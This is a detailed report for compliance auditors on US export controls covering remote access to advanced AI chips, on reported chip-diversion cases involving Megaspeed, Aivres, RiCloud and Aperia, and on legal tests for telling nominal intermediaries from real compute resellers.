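- trains AI models for the restricted company
- takes part in training them
- provides AI models to the restricted company

The last of these could cover much ordinary business. A Korean developer might rent 2,000 H100s and sell a finished model to fifty companies, one of them Chinese. All 2,000 chips helped produce the model, but perhaps only 20 of them process the Chinese company's requests. The preamble, as Holland & Knight quotes it, doesn't specify which number to compare with the threshold. The operator can't work out either figure from its own meters, because only the developer knows who its customers are and which machines serve them.

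### What a supplier has to find out

The rule requires suppliers to check their customer's customers as well as the customer itself, as the January 2026 Federal Register rules already did for chip exports to China. Under the new rule, a Taiwanese server maker with an order for 1,000 H100s from a data center in Japan would proceed roughly as follows.

1. The server maker obtains information about the data center's KYC checks, in enough detail to give to BIS on request.
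2. It confirms that those checks cover direct and indirect ownership and control of the data center's customers.
3. It finds out how much capacity restricted companies have or will have, at this site and any linked ones, including through customers that train or supply models for them.
4. If the total is above 12 million TPP, it applies for a license. If the total is lower and nothing else requires a license, it can ship, with a written notice about later uses.
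5. If the data center doesn't answer, it resolves the question before shipping or treats the shipment as one that needs a license.

The last step depends on Note 3 to the new section, which supports Katten's stricter reading of the rule. A data center's "declining or being unable to provide" sufficient information creates a presumption that the supplier knows of the prohibited use, rather than only raising a red flag. Without the note, BIS would have to show that the server maker knew of the use or was aware of a high probability of it. Instead, BIS can rely on the missing information, and the server maker has to show that it resolved the matter in time.

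The presumption is severe for honest companies because it covers "being unable" to answer. Suppose the Japanese operator rents 800 of its chips to a reseller and has never asked who the reseller's customers are. The operator isn't hiding anything, but its inability to answer affects the server maker the same way a refusal would. The server maker will probably press the operator, which will then press the reseller. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects companies to amend their contracts so that they can get this information, including the contracts between a data center's customers and their own customers. A reseller that really does business with its users can collect the information, but a nominal intermediary may have no relationship with the users beyond an invoice, and its failure to answer would become visible at the next hardware order.

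The presumption concerns only what the supplier knew, so an auditor should not report it as proof that a restricted company used the chips. It also applies only when answers are missing. If a reseller returns a complete form with false names, the supplier may reasonably rely on the form unless another fact contradicts it. How much evidence is "sufficient" remains a matter of judgment, particularly when there are several resellers in the chain.

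BIS can also bypass this process by notifying a company directly that particular shipments or customers require a license, so an auditor should ask both the supplier and the operator whether they have received such a notice.

### When the use changes after delivery

A data center operator can buy chips lawfully and still need a license later. If the Japanese operator starts giving a restricted company access to 800 of its H100s in March, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer, even though the machines stay in the same racks under the same operator. The owner, operator or other party making the transfer must obtain the license, even if it had no role in the original export.

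The licensing duty falls on whoever holds the hardware, so a reseller that has only contracts probably does not need its own license. However, the reseller's choice of customers can put the operator in violation. The operator therefore has a strong reason to require notice before the reseller accepts a new customer, and an auditor has reason to look for such a clause.

Under step 4, for each unlicensed shipment made since the rule took effect, the supplier must notify the recipient in writing that providing more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies requires authorization, that the party changing the use must obtain it, and that BIS's KYC guidance applies. The supplier must keep a record of the notice. An operator with the notice on file will find it hard to argue later that it didn't know the rule.

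Data centers that served restricted companies before November 19 have a separate deadline. Those that provide a "significant volume" of compute and want to continue must have a license by February 17, 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, or "face future export restrictions." Applying by then is not enough, so an operator that applies in December could still miss the deadline if BIS decides slowly. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls the 90 days a grandfathering period, while Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that the rule has no grandfather clause. They differ mainly in emphasis, since neither suggests that an old contract exempts a data center after the deadline.

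BIS did not define "significant volume". WilmerHale infers that the agency probably means the 12 million threshold. An operator at 11 million TPP can fairly argue that it needs no license, but would be wise to have the calculation ready.

### Monthly reports on US-headquartered recipients

The rule also requires a license for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of their use. The reports that excuse sales to US-headquartered recipients are due by the first business day of the following month, according to a separate National Law Review (2026) article. Greenberg Traurig lists their contents:

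- each party to the transaction and its role, with the headquarters of its parent companies and the ultimate parents of the consignee and end user
- the final destination and any end users other than the company receiving the shipment
- each product's export classification, name, stock number, TPP and quantity
- the date of each export, reexport or transfer

Katten's summary makes the recipient responsible for these reports, but Greenberg Traurig and WilmerHale assign them to the exporter or supplier, so an auditor would look first in the supplier's files. The auditor can check the reported quantity against the machines at the site, and the reported parent against company registers and management records. If a supplier reported 1,000 H100s for an American company's Malaysian subsidiary, the subsidiary should be able to say where all 1,000 are.

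The reports are less informative about who uses the chips remotely, because they identify the parties to a hardware transaction and not a customer that rents time on the chips six months later. Having an American headquarters also doesn't exempt a company from the 12 million threshold. The Malaysian subsidiary can receive its chips without the new country-based license but still need a license to provide 800 of them to a Chinese company.

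### The older 50 percent test

BIS also relies on a 2023 control that has no minimum size. It requires a license to supply advanced chips "for an entity" that is headquartered in a restricted country or whose ultimate parent is. In the preamble to the November rule, BIS maintains that this phrase has always covered more than deliveries to the entity itself. According to BIS, as quoted by Holland & Knight, the control also applies when such an entity bought the chips, directly or through someone else, or when it remotely uses more than half of a data center's total compute.

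The two tests can give opposite results, as two imaginary data centers show.

| Data center | Used by one restricted company | 12 million TPP test | 50 percent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 60 chips, or 949,920 TPP | Below | Above, at 60 percent |
| 10,000 H100s | 1,000 chips, or 15,832,000 TPP | Above | Below, at 10 percent |

An auditor has to run both tests. The result of the percentage test depends on whether "total compute" means installed capacity or the capacity that customers rent. If a center has 1,000 chips, rents out 600 and provides 350 of those to a restricted company, the company's share is 35 percent of installed capacity and 58 percent of rented capacity. If the test uses rented capacity, a center that fills up slowly could fail in its first months and pass later without losing any customers.

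BIS advises companies that violated the older control to submit a voluntary self-disclosure. But a company that rented most of a data center to a Chinese customer in 2025 violated it only if BIS's interpretation is correct, and Morrison Foerster considers that interpretation contestable. The new threshold removes this uncertainty for shipments after November 19. For earlier arrangements, a report can accurately say only that a rental exceeded 50 percent and that BIS regards such rentals as covered.

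### Two measures that are not in force

The Affiliates Rule would extend restrictions on companies that the US government lists by name to the companies they own. These lists include the Entity List, BIS's main list of foreign parties that face special license requirements. According to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026), the rule would apply automatically to a foreign company if one or more listed parties own at least 50 percent of it, directly or indirectly. The rule would add their stakes together, so two listed companies with stakes of 30 and 25 percent would be enough.

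BIS published the Affiliates Rule on September 30, 2025, and that November suspended it until November 9, 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). It later extended the suspension to January 10, 2027 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026), so the rule remains suspended in early December 2026 and will return after January 10 unless BIS acts again. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) connects these dates to the trade truce between the United States and China, under which China suspended export restrictions on rare earth minerals in exchange.

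The suspension matters less for advanced chips than for other goods, because the ultimate-parent test already covers the subsidiaries of Chinese groups. It matters more for a company with a listed minority owner or a listed parent outside the restricted countries. Crowell & Moring advises that Red Flag 29, an existing duty to follow up signs of listed ownership, continues during the suspension. That may be too strict, since the suspension also covers the rule's amendments to the part of the regulations containing BIS's red-flag guidance. Either way, an auditor should calculate the ownership percentages now, because a shipment planned for late January could fall under a different rule from one in December.

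The other measure is the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for KYC checks in cloud computing. It included a requirement to report foreign customers that trained large AI models with potential for malicious cyber activity, which was based on the now-revoked Executive Order 14110. The identity checks were based on a separate order from January 2021, so the revocation did not by itself end them. But the department does not appear to have issued a final rule, and a proposal imposes no duties.

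The November rule does not cover data centers in the United States, although the 2024 proposal would have. As a result, a Chinese company's subsidiary that wants to rent 2,000 H100s may now face closer questions about its parent company if it rents in Japan than if it rents in Virginia.

### Does BIS have authority over computing services?

WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the statutory authority for everything in the rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes the agency to regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items, and a customer that rents computing time receives no chip, software or technology. BIS took the same view in its earlier guidance. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have extended its powers to cloud access, which suggests that it didn't already have them. The bill has not become law.

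The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not appear to have answered this objection directly, but its rule contains a partial answer. BIS calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls" and applies the license requirement to the chips, not to the rental contract. For chips that have already arrived, it relies on the concept of an in-country transfer, which US export regulations define as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. A transfer can therefore take place without the chips moving.

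This answer is strongest for new shipments, because the chips cross a border and BIS has long restricted exports according to their intended use. It is weaker when an operator later changes customers, because the operator still has the machines and still rents them out, and a court would have to accept that a new tenant changes the end use. It looks weakest for the 90-day deadline, because an operator that continues to serve the same customers has changed nothing, and WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify the prohibition that the license would lift. BIS may be using the threat of "future export restrictions" to get around this problem, since the agency does not have to prove that an operator's existing service was illegal before making it harder for that operator to buy more chips.

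An auditor can prepare for either outcome by recording the dates of each delivery, change of customer and service that continued unchanged after November 19. If a court upholds only the controls on new shipments, the delivery records will still be valid evidence, and the auditor won't have to separate them from findings that depended on the rest of the rule.

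## What have the known cases revealed?

Megaspeed, Aivres, RiCloud AI and Aperia have all faced questions about whom they buy AI chips for, but their legal positions differ. The United States added Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, to its Entity List on November 23, 2026, but has announced no charges against it. Aivres, formerly the US business of the Chinese server maker Inspur, is not on the list, though federal officials have begun looking into the company. The US government has not accused RiCloud AI, a Chinese-owned cloud company in California, of wrongdoing. Prosecutors in Singapore have charged three Aperia companies with fraud, and the group's chief executive has pleaded not guilty.

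All four were official Nvidia partners, so each had already satisfied at least one large supplier.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed's legal entity began in 2015 as an offshoot of the Chinese gaming company 7Road. According to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, it was inactive before it took its present name in March 2023, when Alice Huang became a director. CNN found in trade records that the company had since bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips and equipment. Bloomberg, cited in HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*, put imports by Megaspeed and its affiliates at no less than $4.6 billion up to November 2025.

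Bloomberg reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* that Nvidia approved the company as a partner within four days of its launch in 2023. That is hardly enough time to inspect a data center, and a new business has no accounts to review. A search of the company register might even have been reassuring, because it would have shown that the firm was eight years old.

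US investigators suspect that Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Whether Chinese companies rented its machines in Southeast Asia is a separate question. If a Chinese customer uses servers that stay in Malaysia, Megaspeed is acting as an ordinary cloud operator, and the law on such rentals was unsettled until November 2026. But Megaspeed was a nominal intermediary for any servers that went on to China, even if it did real business with the rest.

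Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, according to MeriTalk's summary of a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments. In June, Commerce agents inspected Megaspeed on site with Singaporean authorities and interviewed Huang. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. Megaspeed had been on the list for about four months when the New York Times reported on its purchases in October 2025. At the time, Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had any China ties, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*.

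The November 2026 listing covers Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. All six were linked to Megaspeed, a Commerce official said in The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). They include Swiftdata, which owns Megaspeed; Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary; and Apex Enterprise Solutions, which belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Alibaba calls the listing of Apex a mistake and says Apex never diverted controlled chips, according to Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens*. BIS will review license applications for all seven companies under a "presumption of denial," Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports.

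A listing restricts trade on the basis of risk and does not establish a crime. Mint reported in mid-November that the authorities had disclosed no charges against Megaspeed, and Bloomberg still described the company as under investigation after the listing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested that Nvidia sold to "obviously pass-through shell companies," but this is a political accusation, not a finding.

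Singapore has been investigating separately since February 2025 whether declarations about server purchases were inaccurate, and police have looked into whether the servers were sent on from Malaysia. The police found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed such an offence, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*. But they warned her for giving inaccurate information that played down her role at Megaspeed, and barred her from returning. She was a director only from March to November 2023, but Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs described her as a former chief executive, chairperson and key controller. An auditor who relied on the list of directors would have missed most of her influence.

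Megaspeed and six individuals remain under investigation in Singapore, and Business Today reports that Malaysia is investigating a Megaspeed subsidiary. Governments have not always shared what they know with each other. Singapore learned of Washington's interest in Megaspeed only at the June 2025 inspection. It later asked the Justice Department and the FBI repeatedly about the US server supplier Super Micro Computer and "received limited information or assistance," according to The Standard's *Singapore says barred Alice Huang from re-entry in February*.

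Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says that it complies with US export controls, that it has hired a US law firm to verify this independently, and that Huang left on August 30, 2025.

### Aivres

The United States put Inspur Group on the Entity List in March 2023. Soon afterwards, the sign outside its Silicon Valley office changed from Inspur to Aivres. A New York Times investigation of the business, republished by The Indian Express, drew on thousands of shipment records, corporate documents and supply contracts, as well as reporters' visits to sites in China, Southeast Asia and California.

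Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, including more than $3 billion of computers and equipment with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The recipients included Megaspeed and Aolani, which both provide cloud services to Alibaba and ByteDance, according to IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners With Access to Its Most Advanced*. Court filings describe Aivres as an indirect subsidiary of IEIT Systems, part of the Inspur group.

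None of the formal checks stopped this trade. The Entity List applies to particular companies at particular addresses. Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes* reports that BIS added six Inspur subsidiaries in March 2025, but Aivres was never listed. Nvidia's sales to Aivres within the United States were not exports. When Aivres then shipped the servers abroad, the ultimate-parent test applied to the companies receiving them, not to the Chinese-owned exporter.

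An earlier Wall Street Journal investigation traced about 2,300 Blackwell chips through an Indonesian telecoms provider, in an arrangement that involved Aivres. Lawyers told the newspaper that the arrangement complied with the export restrictions of the time, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*.

Aivres would probably pass a test of business substance too. Jordan Nanos of the research firm SemiAnalysis told the Times that Aivres had the same servers, employees and offices as Inspur. It is therefore a working business, but a restriction on its parent does not cover it because it is a separate legal entity. US law also forbids companies from buying restricted products on behalf of a listed company, so an investigator would need evidence of whose orders Aivres was filling.

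The suspended Affiliates Rule could change Aivres's position after January 10, 2027, if listed companies own at least half of it. The description "indirect subsidiary" does not establish that they do, because a company can control another with a smaller stake. An auditor needs the ownership percentage at each level of the chain.

The Times also found that a new company called Maginfra had imported more than $700 million of servers from Malaysia into China in six months, including over 1,500 at prices typical of advanced AI machines. The customs entries gave unit prices but did not describe the chips inside. Maginfra has no direct formal link to Inspur. But its address is down the road from Inspur's headquarters, many of its patents name inventors who have worked for Inspur, and the legal representative of its parent company has held posts at firms connected with Inspur's subsidiaries or investment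 partners. A reporter who visited Maginfra's registered office found a small locked room with a few empty desks.

BIS nevertheless approved a license this year for Maginfra to receive Nvidia's less powerful H200 chips. The license means Maginfra had passed an official review, but it doesn't show whether the earlier imports were lawful.

Aivres, Inspur and Maginfra did not respond to the Times. Nvidia said it sells to well-known partners that work with it to comply with export rules. IBTimes UK notes that the trade records do not establish any illegal transfer of restricted chips to China, and it was unclear how far the federal inquiry into Aivres had progressed.

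### RiCloud AI

RiCloud AI is in San Jose, and its parent, Yuxing InfoTech Investment Holdings, is headquartered in Shenzhen and listed on the Hong Kong stock market. Yeni Şafak's *Chinese-owned firms in US buy Nvidia’s most advanced AI chips* says that CBS News reported on the company in late November 2026 with help from the research group C4ADS, which examined corporate filings and ownership records. Anyone who checked could therefore probably have found the Chinese parent.

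Nvidia made RiCloud a partner in December 2025, about ten weeks after its founding, and later a preferred partner with first access to high-end chips, according to Outlook India's *How Nvidia Chips Reach Firms With Chinese Ownership Despite US Curbs*. Nvidia has not publicly explained what it checked. On December 2, 2025, RiCloud's new business partner, the animation company GIBO (2025), said RiCloud had three gigawatts of computing capacity and partnerships with more than 20 governments. These are extraordinary claims for such a new company, and an auditor would want to see the sites, electricity contracts and signed agreements behind them.

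The most widely reported deal was a $120 million lease of 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese whisky importer. According to UKNIP, a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission describes the deal as a non-binding letter of intent. The letter did not guarantee a final contract or delivery, and the deposit could be refundable under certain conditions. An auditor therefore could not count the $120 million as revenue or the 300 servers as delivered. Tom's Hardware's *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* reports that Agencia has committed to AI data-center deals worth up to $598 million. An auditor would also need to check whether those commitments are binding.

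At the usual eight chips per server, the lease would cover 2,400 chips and about 130 million aggregate TPP, nearly eleven times the remote-access threshold. But a Taiwanese importer's compute does not count toward that threshold merely because its supplier has a Chinese parent. RiCloud's own status could matter more, because if RiCloud wanted the servers delivered to another country, whoever supplied them would have to consider RiCloud's ultimate parent in Shenzhen.

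In November 2025, Nvidia began reporting revenue by customers' headquarters instead of their billing addresses, which attributed another $7.9 billion of its 2024 billings to customers headquartered in China. But according to Outlook India, Nvidia's filings treat sales to RiCloud as US sales, so an auditor cannot rely on the new figures to identify every Chinese-owned customer.

Tom's Hardware describes RiCloud and Aivres as apparent fronts for Chinese companies. For RiCloud, the description goes beyond the evidence, which shows only a Chinese owner, a fast approval and an unusual customer. UKNIP quotes no response from RiCloud. Two US senators have asked the Commerce Department for tighter rules on sales to US subsidiaries of Chinese-owned firms, but their request is not an allegation that RiCloud broke existing law.

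### Aperia and the servers in Shanghai

In *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), the Singapore Police Force alleges that between November 2023 and February 2025, three officers of the Aperia group falsely told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers it was buying. On July 6, 2026, prosecutors charged Aperia International with five counts of fraud and Aperia Cloud Services (II) with two, Singapore Law Watch reports. A third company, A-Speed Infotech, faces one count.

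Another company, Luxuriate Your Life, faces two fraud charges. Its controller allegedly told Super Micro that the company would hold the servers and lease them to other businesses. If the court finds this false, the company will have lied about the function that distinguishes a compute provider from a nominal intermediary.

On November 13, 2026, prosecutors charged a fifth person and two more companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, with acquiring the proceeds of crime. Infobae's *Singapur acusa a un quinto implicado en el caso de los servidores* (2026) reports that the two companies had bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* puts the servers' value at more than $100 million, or roughly $110,000 each. That is well below the usual price of a server with eight of Nvidia's best chips, so many of the servers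 may have contained something else. The authorities say only that the equipment may have contained Nvidia chips. The next hearing is on January 4, 2027.

The case began with an anonymous tip rather than a customs check or a supplier's report, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference with Mr K Shanmugam* (2025). Police then seized 42 laptops, phones and computers and requested bank statements to trace the money, CNA's *2 men charged with fraud over alleged movement of Nvidia chips* reports. They could follow the servers to Malaysia but had "no visibility beyond our borders," in the minister's words. A fraud charge suits such a case because it depends on whether the buyer lied to the supplier, so prosecutors probably don't have to prove that any server reached China.

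Aperia denies wrongdoing, and a defense lawyer has called the charges misguided, Infobae reports.

Chinese loan records later gave evidence of where some servers went. Borrowers in China must report certain financing contracts to a registry run by the central bank's credit agency. In January 2025, a subsidiary of Shanghai Longteng, a company Alice Huang had founded a decade earlier, pledged 193 servers in a Shanghai data center as collateral for financing. Bloomberg found serial numbers in the filings, including those of 22 Dell servers with Nvidia's H800 chips, which the United States has restricted since 2023, according to El Financiero's *Empresa de Alice Huang tenía chips Nvidia prohibidos en China* (2026). A person familiar with the transaction confirmed from the serial numbers that Dell had sold those servers to Aperia.

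This evidence is strong about the machines but weaker about the people involved. The link to Aperia depends on one unnamed source, and the records don't show how the servers reached Shanghai or whether Huang, who gave up her shares in Shanghai Longteng in 2017, took part. The police statement on the Aperia charges mentions neither Nvidia nor Shanghai, so the 22 servers may be unrelated to the transactions before the court. Dell said it stopped sales and support to Aperia International in February 2025 because of concerns about unauthorized diversion. Another 52 of the pledged servers came from Super Micro, which said it had complied with US export law and had not sold Nvidia chips to the Chinese companies involved.

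In late November 2026, Bloomberg reported that a Chinese company, Shanghai Shuoyao, had pledged a rack of 72 Blackwell chips at the same site as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan. Bloomberg entered the rack's serial number in a public warranty database and found that the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte had made it. Gigabyte declined to name the original buyer. Shanghai Shuoyao says it is a service provider to Megaspeed and that their relationship is "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation." Megaspeed had shown investors a rendering of the site in 2024, but Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed itself diverted hardware there.

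Bloomberg also found a customs record from May 2025 for an $11 million shipment from Malaysia to another company active at the site. The record listed the goods as "storage chassis," but the product code was for computing servers, and the unit price of $264,108 was far too high for a chassis. Because all three fields are on the same form, a computer could flag such a mismatch without a physical inspection.

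Reuters examined more of the registry filings and found up to 764 AI servers and modules worth $270 million, according to The Straits Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed US$270 million in AI servers in China*. The article notes that the filings don't prove that the servers contained prohibited chips. But one entry lists 1,024 processors with a combined computing power of "989 PFLOPs," or about 966 trillion operations per second each. That is close to the peak 16-bit speed of Nvidia's H100 and closely related chips. An auditor could use this figure to decide which servers to inspect, but would still need a serial number or a look at the hardware to identify the chips.

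### From signal to action

The table compares the date when each signal was available, at least to someone, with the first known action against the company.

| Case | Signal | Record | Available from | Action | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed | Suspected diversion | Not public; investigators later sought Nvidia's sales records | 2024 | Nvidia's no-sell list, June 2025; Entity List, November 2026 | 6–18 months; about 2–3 years |
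| Aivres | Parent on the Entity List, US subsidiary not | Entity List, court filings | March 2023 | No listing; inquiry of unclear status | Over 3.5 years so far |
| Aivres | Large exports to providers with Chinese customers | Shipment records, contracts | April 2024 | As above | Over 2.5 years so far |
| RiCloud | Chinese parent; partner status after about 10 weeks | Company filings, Nvidia's partner list | December 2025 | None; no accusation | Not applicable |
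| Aperia | Allegedly false end-user statements | Communications with suppliers | November 2023 | Arrests, February 2025 | 15 months |
| Shanghai servers | Serial numbers of restricted hardware | Chinese loan registry | January 2025 | Press report, November 2026 | 22 months |
| Shanghai servers | Description, code and price disagree | Customs record | May 2025 | Press report, November 2026 | 18 months |

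Suppliers acted quickly once the authorities were involved. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed about a month after Commerce asked for its records, and Dell cut off Aperia in the month of the arrests. Neither supplier's own checks had prevented the earlier sales.

Some of the long delays had causes other than a failure to detect violations. Commerce added no companies to the Entity List between October 2025 and the Megaspeed listing. Six current and former officials told the New York Times that the department had become reluctant to pursue cases involving China or Nvidia. The White House disputes this and says that its export controls are the most rigorous in modern history. An auditor should therefore not assume that the authorities have found nothing about an unlisted company.

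Payment records were another signal in a 2025 US prosecution. ALX Solutions sent more than 20 shipments to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia, but the payments came from companies in China and Hong Kong, according to a federal agent's affidavit quoted in *2 Charged with $10s of Millions Worth of Nvidia Chips to China*. More recently, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over a scheme to move Nvidia chips to China through Japan, Indonesia and Hong Kong, CNN reports. Tom's Hardware also mentions nine people indicted in 2026 for illegally exporting Nvidia chips, probably the same group.

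The known cases cover only a small part of the suspected trade. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced chips went to China in violation of export controls in 2025, CNN reports. Even if each of the 917 servers in the latest Singapore charges had contained eight such chips, they would have held 7,336 in total, about 2.5 percent of the low estimate. The cases are also unlikely to be typical. The Shanghai servers came to light through a loan registry because their owners had borrowed against them, and a buyer who paid cash would not have appeared there.

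All four cases concern export controls, and there may be no comparable public case under a safety-reporting threshold. The laws that set these thresholds are new, and New York's has not yet taken effect. Such a case would also be harder for outsiders to find. A developer that split a training run or its revenue between companies would not have to ship anything, so there might be no customs form or misplaced serial number for a journalist to find. The evidence would be in cloud bills, training logs and contracts between the companies, which outsiders seldom see.

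## How does an auditor tell a nominal intermediary from a real business?

An auditor can tell a nominal intermediary from a real business by finding out what the company does and then asking whether anyone would pay for that if the rule did not exist. Counting employees and desks is not enough, because a lawful financing company may have neither, and a company that exists to get around a rule can rent an office. None of the AI laws and export rules described above specifies how much business a compute reseller must do, but there are three developed tests in public contracting and tax law, where the same problem arose earlier.

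### Three tests from other fields

US authorities can set goals for how much of a federally funded road, transit or airport contract goes to disadvantaged businesses, which are small firms owned and controlled by socially and economically disadvantaged people. A main contractor that only wants credit toward the goal could pass an invoice through such a firm and do the work itself. Under the US Department of Transportation's *Participation by Disadvantaged Business Enterprises in Department of Transportation Financial Assistance Programs* (2025), a firm therefore counts only if it performs a "commercially useful function." It must perform, manage and supervise its part of the work. It must also negotiate the price of its materials, decide their quality and quantity, order them and pay for them. Under the guidance in the department's *Disadvantaged Business Enterprise*, the firm needs "a necessary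 and useful role in the project."

A firm fails the test if it is only an "extra participant" through which money passes for the sake of appearance. Officials must check for this by looking at similar transactions, particularly those without a disadvantaged business. They must also presume that a firm has no useful function if its own workforce is responsible for less than 30 percent of the contract's cost, or if it subcontracts more than is normal in its industry. The firm can then rebut this presumption with evidence.

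The trucking rules allow partial credit. In the regulation's example, a firm uses two of its own trucks, two from another disadvantaged business, and six, with drivers, from a company that is not disadvantaged. The firm gets full credit for eight trucks, and only its fee counts for the other two. Equipment that a firm leases from its own main contractor earns no credit, because the US Department of Transportation considers such leases too problematic for the firm's independence. Since October 2025, authorities have had to stop setting contract goals until the certifying bodies re-evaluate the firms, but the test remained in the regulation.

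The second test comes from tax disputes in Denmark that the EU Court of Justice decided in February 2019. The judgment on BAILII, a free legal database, sets out the facts. In one case, a private equity fund had lent about €19.6 million to a Danish company at 9 percent interest. In April 2006 the fund transferred the loan to a Luxembourg company that it had set up the same day, and lent that company the same amount at 9.875 percent. EU law exempted interest payments between related companies in different member states from Danish tax, so the Luxembourg company's position in the chain was valuable. Its accounts show how little it kept:

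| Year | Interest received | Interest owed | Share owed onward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | €1,497,208 | €1,473,675 | 98.4 percent |
| 2007 | €1,192,881 | €1,195,124 | 100.2 percent |

The Court limited the exemption to a company that benefits economically from the interest and can freely decide how to use it. Tax lawyers call this company the "beneficial owner" of the interest, which differs from the beneficial owner of a company. Loyens & Loeff's *Groundbreaking decision of the CJEU on tax avoidance and beneficial ownership* lists the signs of an artificial arrangement. One is passing on all or almost all of the income very soon after receiving it. Others can come from the company's management, balance sheet, costs, staff, premises and equipment. Tiberghien, a law firm, adds setting up a structure close to the start of major new tax legislation. The signs have to be "objective and consistent,"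 according to Legal 500's *CJEU clarifies abuse and beneficial ownership concepts* (2019), so a single sign should not decide a case.

The judgment limits findings of abuse in two ways that are useful to an auditor. Choosing the most favorable tax regime does not by itself create a presumption of abuse, and a finding of abuse requires both a result that defeats the rule's purpose and an intention to obtain the advantage by artificially creating the conditions for it. The tax authority has to prove that the company is a conduit, but it does not have to identify who really benefits (De Brauw, 2019). An auditor can likewise conclude that a reseller is not the real user of its chips before knowing who is. The user's identity still matters under export rules, so the auditor must then try to identify the user.

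The third test is the "Unshell" directive, which the EU considered and then abandoned. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Directive laying down rules to prevent the misuse* (2021) would have started with a filter. A company had to report on its substance if more than 75 percent of its revenue was of certain mostly passive kinds, such as interest or royalties, if it mainly operated across borders, and if it had outsourced both its daily administration and its important decisions. It then had to show three things:

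- premises of its own, or for its exclusive use
- an active bank account of its own in the EU
- either a qualified local director who regularly made independent decisions, or a mostly local and qualified staff

A company that lacked any of these would be presumed a shell. It could rebut the presumption by proving that it controlled its business and bore the risks. It could also get an exemption by showing that the group would owe no more tax without it.

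The proposal needed unanimous approval from EU governments, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2022) explains, and never got it. Business groups had warned during the consultation that a shell was hard to define and that the law might be premature while countries were negotiating a global minimum tax. Financier Worldwide's *Overview of the Unshell Directive* called the text complex and underdeveloped. These objections probably made agreement harder, but they came from businesses and practitioners and may not have been the governments' reasons.

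### A procedure for a compute reseller

These tests would need changes to work for compute resellers. If a reseller buys an hour on a chip for $2.00 and sells it for $2.20, its own work is at most 9 percent of the contract's value, so the American 30 percent presumption would flag almost every honest reseller. The Unshell filter might miss some nominal ones. It covers income from services that a company outsources to its affiliates, so a reseller that buys from an unrelated cloud operator might never face the substance questions.

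An auditor should first write down which rule the reseller could affect and how. The reseller might put a customer below a threshold, supply a headquarters in the right country, or keep the real user's name out of the operator's records. If it could do none of these, an empty office doesn't matter to a compliance audit. Otherwise, the auditor examines seven subjects.

| Subject | Evidence | Sign of a real business | Innocent reason for a poor result |
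|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and skills | Payroll, interviews, support records | Staff can explain the service and have solved problems with it | Small resellers often hire outside engineers |
| Control of hardware | Access settings, contract terms | It can assign capacity and suspend a user | The operator keeps these powers for security |
| Financial risk | Payment terms, deposits, guarantees | It owes the operator even if its user doesn't pay | It is a broker and never buys capacity |
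| Margin | Purchase and sale prices | Its pay fits its work and risk | It is cutting prices to enter the market |
| Independent customers | Customer list, sales correspondence | It found several unrelated customers itself | It is new and has one large customer |
| Instructions | Emails, minutes, approvals | Its own managers choose customers and prices | Its parent sets policy for the whole group |
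| Timing | Incorporation papers, early plans | Its plans predate the rule or blacklisting | The rule created a lawful demand for its service |

An auditor can learn more from the skills of a company's staff than from how many people it employs. Respondents to the Unshell consultation broadly agreed that a missing bank account was a warning sign, but there was no similar agreement about the number of employees. An auditor can ask an employee to describe the last fault a customer reported and how the company dealt with it. A director who has signed every contract should be able to explain why the company accepted one customer and refused another.

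The American trucking rules require a lease to give the firm exclusive use and control of the truck, which suggests a practical test of control for resellers. The auditor can create a test account with the reseller and ask the reseller to suspend it. If the reseller needs its own customer's permission, it has very little control.

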